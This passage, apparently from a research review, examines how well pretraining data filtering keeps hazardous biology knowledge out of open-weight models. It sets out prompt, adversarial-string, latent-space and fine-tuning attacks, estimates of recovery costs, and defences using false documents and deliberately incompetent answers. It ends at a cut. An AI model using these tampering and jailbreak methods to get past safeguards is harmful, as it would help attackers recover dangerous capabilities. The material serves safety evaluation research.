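In an adversarial suffix attack, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes correct answers more probable. The string usually looks like gibberish. O'Brien and colleagues put theirs before the question, making it a prefix, and optimised it on 32 held-out question-and-answer pairs. They say the attacker needs the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The usual form of the search also needs gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. Computing them requires a copy of the weights, but anyone can paste the finished string into a prompt.

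The program can find inputs that no person would think of, but a failed search leaves nearly all possible inputs untried. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

A latent-space attack adds numbers directly to a model's activations as it runs, instead of searching for words. The attacker must be able to run the model and alter its activations, so in practice the model must be open-weight, stolen or the attacker's own. O'Brien and colleagues used this attack at five depths in their 32-layer models, again optimising on 32 held-out questions. At each layer, the activation for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, all of which the attacker can adjust freely, whereas a prompt must consist of real tokens. The attack can therefore put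 the model into states that no prompt would produce. If the knowledge is in the weights but later training has blocked the usual route to it, altering the activations may get round the block. But the optimisation can settle on a poor solution, and some suppressed knowledge may come back only when the weights change.

O'Brien and colleagues required both optimised attacks to work on any question, because a perturbation fitted to one question can force the model to answer "B" whether or not it knows anything. Che and colleagues, whose designs they followed, had made all their attacks universal for the same reason. A perturbation fitted to 32 questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others, so if it raises the score on those, the extra correct answers must come from the model's knowledge or from better guessing.

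The researchers ran each attack three times and reported the mean and the spread. The spread shows how much the result varies by chance between runs of the attack, but not how much it would change if they trained the same filtered model again.

### Results for the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues published the scores under attack as bar charts, and in the text they give the direction of each result but not its size.

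Filtering made the model more resistant to both prompt attacks, particularly on the cloze test, where the filtered models' scores had started close to chance. The latent-space attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions, but it failed on the cloze test.

Filtering could explain the prompt results if it kept most of the knowledge out, but so could weak attacks. A second experiment in the same study shows how easily attacks can be too weak. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two small assistants trained by another team, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They measured compliance with harmful requests instead of biology knowledge, using another model to grade whether the assistant complied and how well. Higher scores mean more successful attacks.

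| Training data | No attack | Few-shot | Adversarial string | Latent-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Filtered for toxic text | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two optimised attacks did worse on the unfiltered assistant than no attack, even though the researchers had tuned them. The few-shot attack, which needs no optimisation or access to the weights, succeeded against both assistants. A tester who had run only the two optimised attacks would have judged both assistants safe.

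The few-shot attack also worked better on the filtered assistant than on the unfiltered one, the reverse of the biology result. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering protects against precise knowledge but not against tendencies such as a willingness to comply. A few examples can show a model how to respond, but they can't supply the contents of thousands of missing biology papers.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what someone could get out of the filtered models, and they think other attacks would probably get more. In its post on the study, EleutherAI invited other researchers to try.

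### Why only the multiple-choice scores rose

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the latent-space attack made the filtered models better at answering multiple-choice questions without restoring any knowledge of biology. A model that sees four options together can compare them, and a perturbation fitted to 32 such questions might make it favour features that the right answers shared, such as length or detail. Some of these clues remain even in the robust subset. They help much less on the cloze test, where the model can't compare the options. Restored knowledge, however, should have made the right answers more probable on both tests.

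This explanation is more plausible because O'Brien and colleagues, unlike Che and colleagues, did not cap the size of their perturbations. A larger perturbation has more scope to create new behaviour in the model, as well as to expose knowledge it already has.

There are still reasons for doubt. The cloze test is not very sensitive, so it might miss a small amount of recovered knowledge. The two tests also use different prompts, so the researchers had to apply the perturbation to different prompts in each, and the cloze version of the attack may just have been weaker.

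Extra practice with multiple-choice questions had earlier raised the weakly filtered model's robust score by only a little. This also seems at first to count against the explanation, since the practice might have taught better guessing if that were easy to learn. But the practice questions came from general exams, where the clues may differ from those in WMDP-Bio. The 32 questions used for the latent-space attack probably resembled the test much more closely.

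The models are public, so other researchers could test the explanation without training anything from scratch. The simplest experiment would repeat the attack without the questions, showing only the answer options. If the score rose by as much as before, most of the gain would have to come from clues in the options. Some of those clues depend on biology, so the test would be imperfect. Another experiment would fit the perturbation to multiple-choice questions about law and then apply it to biology questions. The gain should carry over if the perturbation improves guessing in general, but not if it only gives access to hidden biology knowledge.

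O'Brien and colleagues already have a suitable set of new questions, made for another experiment. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, with instructions to keep the options similar in length and avoid making the correct one the longest. If the attack works by favouring long options, it should be much less effective on these questions. The most informative check would be to have the perturbed model answer in its own words and ask biologists to mark the answers. This would take more labour, but it would show whether the model gives answers an attacker could use.

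Attacks can also raise scores by repairing general damage to a model, without recovering knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model so badly damaged by unlearning that it stopped working properly. Fine-tuning it on the forgotten subject raised its score, but mainly by repairing some of that damage. A tester who sees a score rise under attack should therefore check whether scores on unrelated subjects also rose.

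### How well activation attacks predict other attacks

A developer can't test a model against prompts that no one has invented yet. Che and colleagues proposed directly tampering with the model's activations or weights instead, much as engineers design buildings for heavier loads than they expect. A model that withstands this tampering may withstand an unfamiliar prompt too. Activation attacks also need less computing. Che and colleagues' latent-space attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while their main search for adversarial strings took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and at most a few dozen backward passes.

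They tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they had made using eight unlearning methods to suppress biology knowledge. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version. The table gives scores on the full WMDP-Bio test for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. Tampering here includes fine-tuning, which was usually the most effective attack.

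| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

For RepNoise and PB&J, the best of five prompt attacks gained only one point, but tampering recovered more than 30, so the knowledge was still there. This is the clearest evidence that a failed prompt attack is a poor test of what the weights contain. The original model, in the top row, is a useful control. It had no suppressed knowledge, but a prompt attack still raised its score by five points, so a gain of that size in an unlearned model could come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge.

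Adding more prompt attacks of the same kind would not have helped much, because a model that resisted one tended to resist them all. Across the 65 models, correlations between the success of different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Che and colleagues also analysed all 11 attacks using principal component analysis, which reduces many related measurements to a few underlying ones. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the attacks raised scores. Fine-tuning on biology text followed a different pattern from the other attacks.

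In this setting, latent-space attacks predicted fairly well how much hazardous knowledge a model would reveal under the strongest prompt attack. Models that revealed more when the researchers perturbed the numbers representing the input tokens also tended to reveal more under that prompt attack. When the researchers used four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation between the strongest prompt attack's predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

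Tampering results were worse at predicting the success of a more realistic test, a private prompt attack that AISI supplied and most of the team could not access. The clearest remaining correlations came from deleting the least important weights and from fine-tuning on unrelated text. Prediction was also poor when the researchers switched from WMDP-Bio to AISI's own test of biological capabilities. A latent-space attack on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how much hazardous knowledge can be extracted from a model on another.

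These findings may not apply to filtered models. All 65 models came from one original that had learned the biology, and they differed in how well unlearning had suppressed it. A filtered model may have learned little of it in the first place, in which case there is no reason to expect the same correlations. Che and colleagues also measured success with the full multiple-choice test, so the results of different attacks could agree partly because the attacks all improve the models' guessing.

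Later work on unlearned models gives more reason to distrust a single negative result. *REBEL* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that drew answers from models that had scored near chance on a sample of 100 WMDP-Bio questions. Reading activations can also miss knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applied the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict. The logit lens did not recover the forgotten knowledge when unlearning had altered those activations, but attacks that changed the weights often restored scores to nearly their original level.

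A failed attack should be stronger evidence of missing knowledge in a filtered model than in an unlearned one. Unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also reports, so an attack that fails on an unlearned model was probably too weak. If an attack fails on a filtered model, the model is more likely to lack the knowledge, though how much more likely depends on how much the filter missed.

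Latent-space attacks are still worth running, since they take little compute and can expose weaknesses that prompts miss, but they don't give a safe upper limit on what prompts could extract. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on biology text came closer to giving that limit. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat AISI's private attack on 60.

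## Attacks by fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning retrains a model on text about the hazardous subject. It can uncover knowledge the model already has and supply knowledge it lacks. Benign fine-tuning uses unrelated text, which supplies almost nothing about the subject. So if a model answers more biology questions correctly after training on articles about architecture, the knowledge was probably already in its weights.

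Benign fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard that only suppresses knowledge, but a model trained on filtered data doesn't rely on such a safeguard. Testing with benign fine-tuning also reflects an ordinary use of open-weight models, which companies often fine-tune on internal documents.

### The attacks in *Deep Ignorance*

For adversarial fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection of proxy papers that had supplied the filter's keywords. They trained each model on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. Each training step used 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the length of the attack was

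16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens per step

305,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 9,300 steps

which O'Brien and colleagues round up to 10,000. The papers were unusually good material for an attack, because they included the sources of WMDP-Bio's questions. A real attacker would rarely have text so well matched to what they wanted to know.

The researchers attacked each model four times and averaged the results. Two runs updated all the weights, and the other two used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. Mixing Wikipedia text into the papers did not strengthen the attack. For benign fine-tuning, they kept the same settings but trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared the filtered models with the unfiltered one and with versions of the unfiltered one protected by circuit breaking.

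The filtered models resisted adversarial fine-tuning better than the circuit-broken ones on both the robust questions and the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues reported an advantage of more than a factor of ten. The difference was even clearer after benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The two defences had scored about equally well before any attack, so a developer who tested only the unattacked models would have had no reason to prefer filtering.

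These attacks ran for more steps than any in the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list for comparison. The longest earlier attack ran for 3,000 steps but used only one example per step. The largest earlier attacks by number of examples used at most 64,000, compared with about 160,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, or about two and a half times as many.

The attack was still not the strongest possible. In a later experiment on models trained with false documents, the researchers found that gradually raising the learning rate at the start made fine-tuning attacks slightly more successful. They plotted the main results as curves but did not state in the text how close the filtered models came to the unfiltered model's score by the end. Their phrase "up to 10,000 steps" leaves open whether the resistance would have lasted much longer.

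Filtering gave much less protection against fine-tuning for compliance than against fine-tuning for factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took the two small assistants from the previous section, one of which had been trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. After five passes, or 1,218 steps, the filtered assistant was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one.

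### What the attacker has to pay for

The computing for such an attack is cheap. Training on 305 million tokens would take about nine processor-hours at the speed of the models' original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure, price one run at about $50, and conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and that a single run restores the lost knowledge, which the published text of *Deep Ignorance* doesn't establish.

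O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the bottleneck, and they base their estimate of its cost on the $200,000 spent on WMDP. That sum is a poor guide because it also paid for experts to write and check thousands of questions in three subjects, and an attacker doesn't need a benchmark. The papers in the collection already existed, and researchers can apply to download it.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Someone who wanted hazardous knowledge rather than proxy knowledge would have to find it, recognise it and leave out wrong or irrelevant material. A person who could do this well would already know much of the subject.

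One experiment suggests that the choice of text matters a great deal. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, describes fine-tuning the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP papers. The researchers estimated how much each token had contributed to performance on the robust questions. When they repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens, the model's loss on the questions (a measure of error) rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

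Much of the attack's effect therefore came from a small part of the text. An attacker with only that part might need far less data, although the researchers did not try training on it alone. Finding that part required the whole collection and the correct answers to the test, and a beginner would have neither. Some of the influential tokens may have helped the model with multiple-choice technique instead of biology, since the test showed it all four options.

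### Protein models and public data

For many biological models, attackers can get the removed material from public databases. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to predict hidden ones. Scientists use such models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release the weights and rely on filtering the training data as a safeguard. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, and its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants and animals.

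Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested how well this safeguard works and how long it lasts. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used model family. They trained some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. The widest filter, which also covered close relatives of viral proteins, removed 4.8% of the entries.

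Filtering made every model worse at predicting viral sequences but left prediction of non-viral ones almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. One test measured how well predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. However, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the lost performance, so the average is weak evidence about the others.

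The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computing this took, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The dollar figures use the study's assumptions about processor efficiency and a price of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100.

| Parameters | To match sequence prediction | Cost | To match mutation prediction | Cost |
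|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about $1 | under 0.15 | under $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The recovered models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but at 650 million parameters the damage was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed. The recovery also seems to have been thorough. When the researchers trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

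Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but their results only weakly support this. A 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as much computation per token as a 650-million-parameter one, which could explain the whole increase in cost between those two sizes. If the number of tokens stayed the same and the cost rose in proportion to size, recovery would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters, which would deter some individuals but few organisations.

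The study also gives a reason to run benign tests with data closer to the hazardous subject. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter was not meant to remove, closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. It closed 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. Wikipedia articles are far from the subject of *Deep Ignorance*, so a developer should also try harmless text on a closer subject, such as general microbiology.

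These results don't show that a language model would recover as easily. The protein researchers fine-tuned on up to 1.3 billion tokens of the same kind of data that the filter had removed, in the same form. An attacker on a language model may have to assemble scattered text, some of which may never have been published. The researchers left the cost of collecting data out of their estimates, which is reasonable for public protein sequences but less so for other hazardous knowledge. They also trained each model only once, and they tested how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, which doesn't directly measure an ability to cause harm.

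Attackers may also need less technical skill than they used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that fine-tuning a filtered biological model used to take time and experience in computational biology, and argues that AI coding assistants are lowering this requirement.

### Two yardsticks for recovery

Other researchers have reported that filtered language models recover after very little fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi found that a one-billion-parameter model trained on data filtered to remove medical documents needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model. That is about 1/3,000 of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*, or two to three training steps at 40,960 tokens per step. A poor filter is unlikely to explain this quick recovery, since theirs removed 99% of medical documents in a test.

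O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi, following Rathi and Radford, measured loss on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower average over many articles means the model predicts medical text better. Glarou and Jaggi counted the model as recovered when its loss fell to that of an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned.

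Most tokens in a medical article are not medical facts. A model can predict much of "Patients were randomly assigned to receive" from ordinary English and the conventions of journals, and a few training steps can teach it those conventions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of tokens depend on style and 10% on medical knowledge:

| Model | Loss on style tokens | Loss on knowledge tokens | Average loss |
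|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| Filtered | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.40 |
| Filtered, after a few steps | 1.78 | 6.00 | 2.20 |

The filtered model has caught up with the unfiltered model on average without learning any medicine, because it received training on journal prose that the unfiltered model did not.

The measured gaps fit this explanation, because the filtered one-billion-parameter model had much less to recover on PubMed than on medical questions. Before the attack, its loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it typically gave the right token about 81% as much probability. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.27 higher, which corresponds to 28% as much probability.

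Glarou and Jaggi also tested whether question-answering recovered along with the PubMed loss in their three smaller model sizes. The table shows the 521-million-parameter models, and its last two columns give the loss on correct answers to medical questions, compared with the unfiltered model. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations towards a random direction when it processes text on the target subject. They applied it to an already filtered model.

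| Method | Tokens to match PubMed loss | Answer loss before | Answer loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering with RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |

When the filtered model matched the unfiltered one at predicting PubMed text, it was slightly worse at medical questions than before the attack. The other two model sizes showed the same pattern. The quick recovery in this study is compatible with the long resistance in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can recover its ability to predict text in a subject long before it recovers knowledge of the facts.

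The bottom row also shows the difference between hidden and absent knowledge within a single model. RMU raised the answer loss far above the level from filtering alone. About four steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all of RMU's increase, but the increase from filtering remained.

The choice of measure affects the comparison between defences too. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, judged by loss on PubMed, while the removal of individual medical tokens took 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested their models with questions, had found that document filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. The unlearning methods, subjects and model sizes also differed, so the choice of measure may account for only part of the gap. The *Deep Ignorance* models are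 public, and measuring their loss on unseen papers throughout the same attack could help to show how much it matters.

An ability can recover before the loss does. In the largest protein models, the ability to predict mutations returned after about a third of the computing needed to match sequence prediction. A developer should therefore track both the loss and a test of the ability an attacker would want, and report them after equal amounts of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi tried several learning rates on each model and reported the one that restored it fastest. This is also worth copying, since it makes a defence less likely to look strong only because the attack used poorly suited settings.

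Both measures compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and matching the unfiltered model may mean very little if that model is weak. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 53% on WMDP-Bio. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models, including 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. An attacker would gain more by downloading one of those than by fully restoring a *Deep Ignorance* model. For a developer deciding whether to release a capable model, the more important measure is how dangerous the model could become after an attack.

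### Testing gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, using a method it called malicious fine-tuning. It trained the model on biology, with web browsing, and on computer-security challenges that required it to write and run code. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so the attack could improve the model's skill at tasks as well as its knowledge.

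According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in either field, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model, without any such training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

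OpenAI had outside reviewers examine the method. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft of the paper and preliminary results. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not publish the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, so other researchers can't compare the strength of its attack with that of their own attacks.

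A test of this type is more useful for a release decision than a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, but its result can become outdated because the weights stay available while training methods improve and attackers find better data. The comparison with existing open models is also weak because each release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next. OpenAI's test also could not show whether filtering had made gpt-oss safer. That would have required running the same attack on a version trained without the filter.

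## What false documents added to a filtered model

Filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models harder to retrain than circuit breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that teaching a model incorrect information would add to this resistance, and trained two more models to test this. The false documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on proxy knowledge.

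### Two ways to corrupt a paper

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite passages from real papers to contain wrong information, whereas Anthropic had started from a description of an invented world. The team used the same 24,453 papers on proxy knowledge as in its fine-tuning attacks.

The collection had two versions. For the "weak" corruption, Claude had to write text that a non-expert would find plausible. It left common knowledge alone and replaced more advanced material, such as numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and chemicals, with wrong alternatives, which could include made-up words. For the "strong" corruption, Claude kept the main subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. Claude was told to make the result "somewhat nonsensical".

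The passages below are invented, and show what each style would do to a harmless text about yogurt.

| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Original | Yogurt makers heat milk to 85°C, cool it to 43°C and add two bacteria, *Lactobacillus bulgaricus* and *Streptococcus thermophilus*. The bacteria turn lactose into lactic acid, which makes the protein casein set. |
| Weak corruption | Yogurt makers heat milk to 58°C, cool it to 21°C and add two bacteria, *Lactobacillus moravicus* and *Streptococcus cryophilus*. The bacteria turn maltose into fumaric acid, which makes the protein velactin set. |
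| Strong corruption | Yogurt makers heat the nucleus to 9°C, cool it to the cell membrane and add two ribosomes, the vacuole and the chloroplast. The mitochondria turn yogurt into chromosomes, which makes the cytoplasm divide. |

Someone might follow the weak version and waste a batch of milk. Although nobody would follow the strong version, it might still disrupt the links a model forms between a subject and its real vocabulary, which could slow relearning.

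O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on each version of the false papers, using the strong filter for both models in pretraining and annealing. They compared these two models with models trained on filtered data without the false papers. They describe mixing the false papers into the annealing data, but their release page for the two models lists the corruption under post-training, so the exact stage is uncertain.

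### Results under attack

The only encouraging result came from the fine-tuning attacks. The models trained on false documents relearned proxy knowledge slightly more slowly than the model with filtering alone when measured on the robust multiple-choice questions, but not when measured on the cloze test.

The false documents did not improve resistance to few-shot prompts, adversarial strings or latent-space attacks on either test, and sometimes reduced it. O'Brien and colleagues found that, apart from slowing relearning, the documents were more likely to raise a model's score than lower it. They presented these results in charts and described both styles of corruption together, without giving the size of any effect.

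Small differences here are weak evidence in either direction. The study trained only one model on each style of corruption, and its models with different filters varied by almost three points on the robust questions.

Relearning speed can also change for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) showed this by rescaling weights in the unfiltered and strongly filtered models. A language model calculates how much each token should draw on the others by multiplying two sets of weights. Multiplying one set by eight and dividing the other by eight leaves the product, and therefore every answer, unchanged. But fine-tuning adjusts the two sets separately, so the rescaled model learns at a different rate.

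After a short fine-tuning attack of 293 steps, the strongly filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher with this rescaling than without it. Rescaling the unfiltered model by a factor of 24 in the opposite direction lowered its score after the attack by 17.3 points. The attack used plain gradient descent, a training rule sensitive to the scale of the weights, so the effect might be smaller with other rules. Annealing on different text also changes the weights in many ways, and any of these changes could slow relearning a little without giving the model a false belief.

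### Why some scores rose

The higher scores surprised O'Brien and colleagues, because wrong information about biology should not teach a model the right answers. They speculate that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the test questions.

Other results from the study make this plausible. Strong filtering had lowered scores most on the shortcut questions, so using the clues seems to depend partly on training on biology text. False papers could restore some of that ability. A model trained on text that often uses a technical term might favour an answer containing it without having learned what the term means.

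If the explanation is right, weakly corrupted papers should raise scores more than strongly corrupted ones, because they keep more of the style and vocabulary of real research. Researchers could check this with the released models.

Clues of this kind are less useful on the cloze test, where the model cannot compare the options. Familiarity could still affect the score, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of each answer. Training on thousands of imitation papers would make scientific phrasing more probable, but it is unclear why this would favour right answers over wrong ones.

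Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues say that incorrect text can't teach correct facts "if done correctly", but neither of their styles removes everything true. In the yogurt example, the weak version still includes the facts that makers heat the milk, cool it and add bacteria, and that an acid makes a protein set. A model trained on it could correctly explain why yogurt thickens. Even the sample of strong corruption in Claude's instructions, a passage about a bacterium, still lists the polymerase chain reaction, a standard laboratory technique that can identify bacteria, as a way to identify it.

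The filter had removed papers like these from the training data, so any true statements left in the rewritten versions would have put some of that knowledge back. The collection also includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, which makes it more likely that those statements would help on the test. Searching the rewritten papers for sentences that answer test questions would show how often this happened.

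### Why the documents gave so little protection

The falsehoods did little to protect the model, and neither better guessing nor surviving facts explains why. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their "unstructured, pointwise" method did not give the models a coherent set of false beliefs. Claude worked through the passages separately, with no shared false account to follow. For example, ten papers on yogurt could end up with ten different temperatures, and a model might learn from them that the temperature varies, but not that it is 21°C.

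Another problem with weak corruption is that it also changes names. The example rewrite in Claude's instructions changes the name of the bacterium itself, so its false statements describe an organism that doesn't exist. If Claude's rewrites did the same, the false statements might not affect the model's answers to questions that use the real name.

The documents probably also repeated each falsehood too rarely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a typical design for synthetic documents, with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total) for a single false claim or a small group of related ones. The proxy papers contain about 150 million tokens, so at the same rate a rewritten collection of similar length could implant seven or eight such claims or groups. The rewritten papers contained far more false statements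 than that, most of which may have appeared only once or a few times.

The rewritten papers made up about 0.3% of the 50 billion annealing tokens if the model read each one once. Slocum and colleagues had used equal numbers of synthetic documents and ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text also affected how strongly models believed the false claims. The false papers may therefore have been too diluted to have much effect, even if they had been consistent.

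WMDP-Bio cannot show whether the models believed the false documents, because it only counts correct answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about the subject and scores 25% by guessing, and false documents then give it a firm wrong belief about half the questions. Its score falls to 12.5% if those wrong answers are among the options, because it gets all of those questions wrong, but stays at 25% if they are not, because it still has to guess. The false claims Claude invented would rarely have matched the wrong options in an existing test.

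The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether false documents could mislead an attacker who asks open questions. It provides better evidence about relearning, which WMDP-Bio can measure. The false documents gave only a slight benefit against relearning.

### Whether there was anything to overwrite

The filtered model may also have had too little true knowledge for false documents to displace. O'Brien and colleagues do not propose this explanation, which is inferred from the scores. With strong filtering alone, the model was already at chance on the cloze test. Much of its remaining margin above chance on the robust questions probably came from clues in the answer options, which false documents would not remove.

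The filtered model's lack of true knowledge explains, at most, why scores did not fall before the attacks. It does not explain why the documents gave so little protection against fine-tuning, because a false belief could still compete with the true facts an attacker teaches the model. The lack of knowledge should also have made the falsehoods easier to implant, since models most readily accept claims that don't contradict anything they know.

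### Training models to give incompetent answers

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a related defence on the two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants described earlier, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They had Claude rewrite the answers in a dataset of harmful requests and answers so that they still complied with the requests but would not work. They told Claude to make the answers plausible and give no hint that anything was wrong. They then fine-tuned both assistants on the rewritten answers.

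GPT-4o graded the assistants on 250 other requests, and higher scores again mean more successful attacks.

| Assistant | No attack | Few-shot | Adversarial string | Latent-space | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Unfiltered, with incompetent answers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Filtered | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
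| Filtered, with incompetent answers | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The defence helped in only one case, cutting the success of few-shot attacks on the unfiltered assistant from 0.67 to 0.29. It did almost nothing against the same attack on the filtered assistant. It made neither assistant more resistant to fine-tuning, in which the attacker trained on the original harmful answers.

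The scores without fine-tuning are harder to interpret. They rose partly because the training, by design, taught the assistants to comply. O'Brien and colleagues used a modified version of the StrongREJECT grader to rate whether an answer complied and how correct and specific it was. The original StrongREJECT averages its two quality ratings. If the modified version does too, an answer that is completely wrong but very specific scores 0.5. Scores of 0.24 to 0.37 could then come from answers that would fail, as the researchers intended. Publishing the correctness ratings separately would show whether they did.

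The few-shot benefit appeared only in the unfiltered assistant, which fits the idea that false content helps more when a model has something to overwrite. The support is weak because the filter removed toxic text rather than text about a scientific subject, and the researchers tested only one assistant of each kind. They also trained the assistants on answers to requests, so the result may not apply to documents a model reads as ordinary text.

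### How Anthropic's test differed

Anthropic's proof of concept had seemed to work. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always gave false information when a jailbreak got past its refusals. But that experiment had little in common with the one on the filtered model beyond the general idea of training on false documents.

| | Anthropic's proof of concept | False papers in *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Four narrow subjects | Everything in 24,453 papers |
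| Coherence | Documents that all followed one detailed description | Passages rewritten separately |
| Training stage | After the model had become an assistant | Annealing |
| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no filtering of these subjects | A 6.9-billion-parameter model, strongly filtered |
| Test | Whether open answers were false | Whether the model found the true answer |
| Attacks | Prompts | Prompts, activations and fine-tuning |

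The choice of test alone could explain much of the difference. Anthropic counted a false answer as a success. On WMDP-Bio, a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model guessed or believed it, so a model with firm false beliefs could look no better defended than one that knew nothing.

The number of facts and the coherence of the documents probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues used 40,000 consistent documents on a narrow subject, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to falsify a whole research field in one pass. The training stage itself probably mattered less, but mixing the papers into a large annealing corpus would have diluted them.

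The results are compatible, because Anthropic did not test whether the false beliefs it trained into models would survive fine-tuning on true information, and O'Brien and colleagues did not report whether their models gave convincing false answers. A developer could still hope that consistent false documents would mislead attackers, but has no good evidence that the documents would also slow retraining.

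### An experiment to separate the explanations

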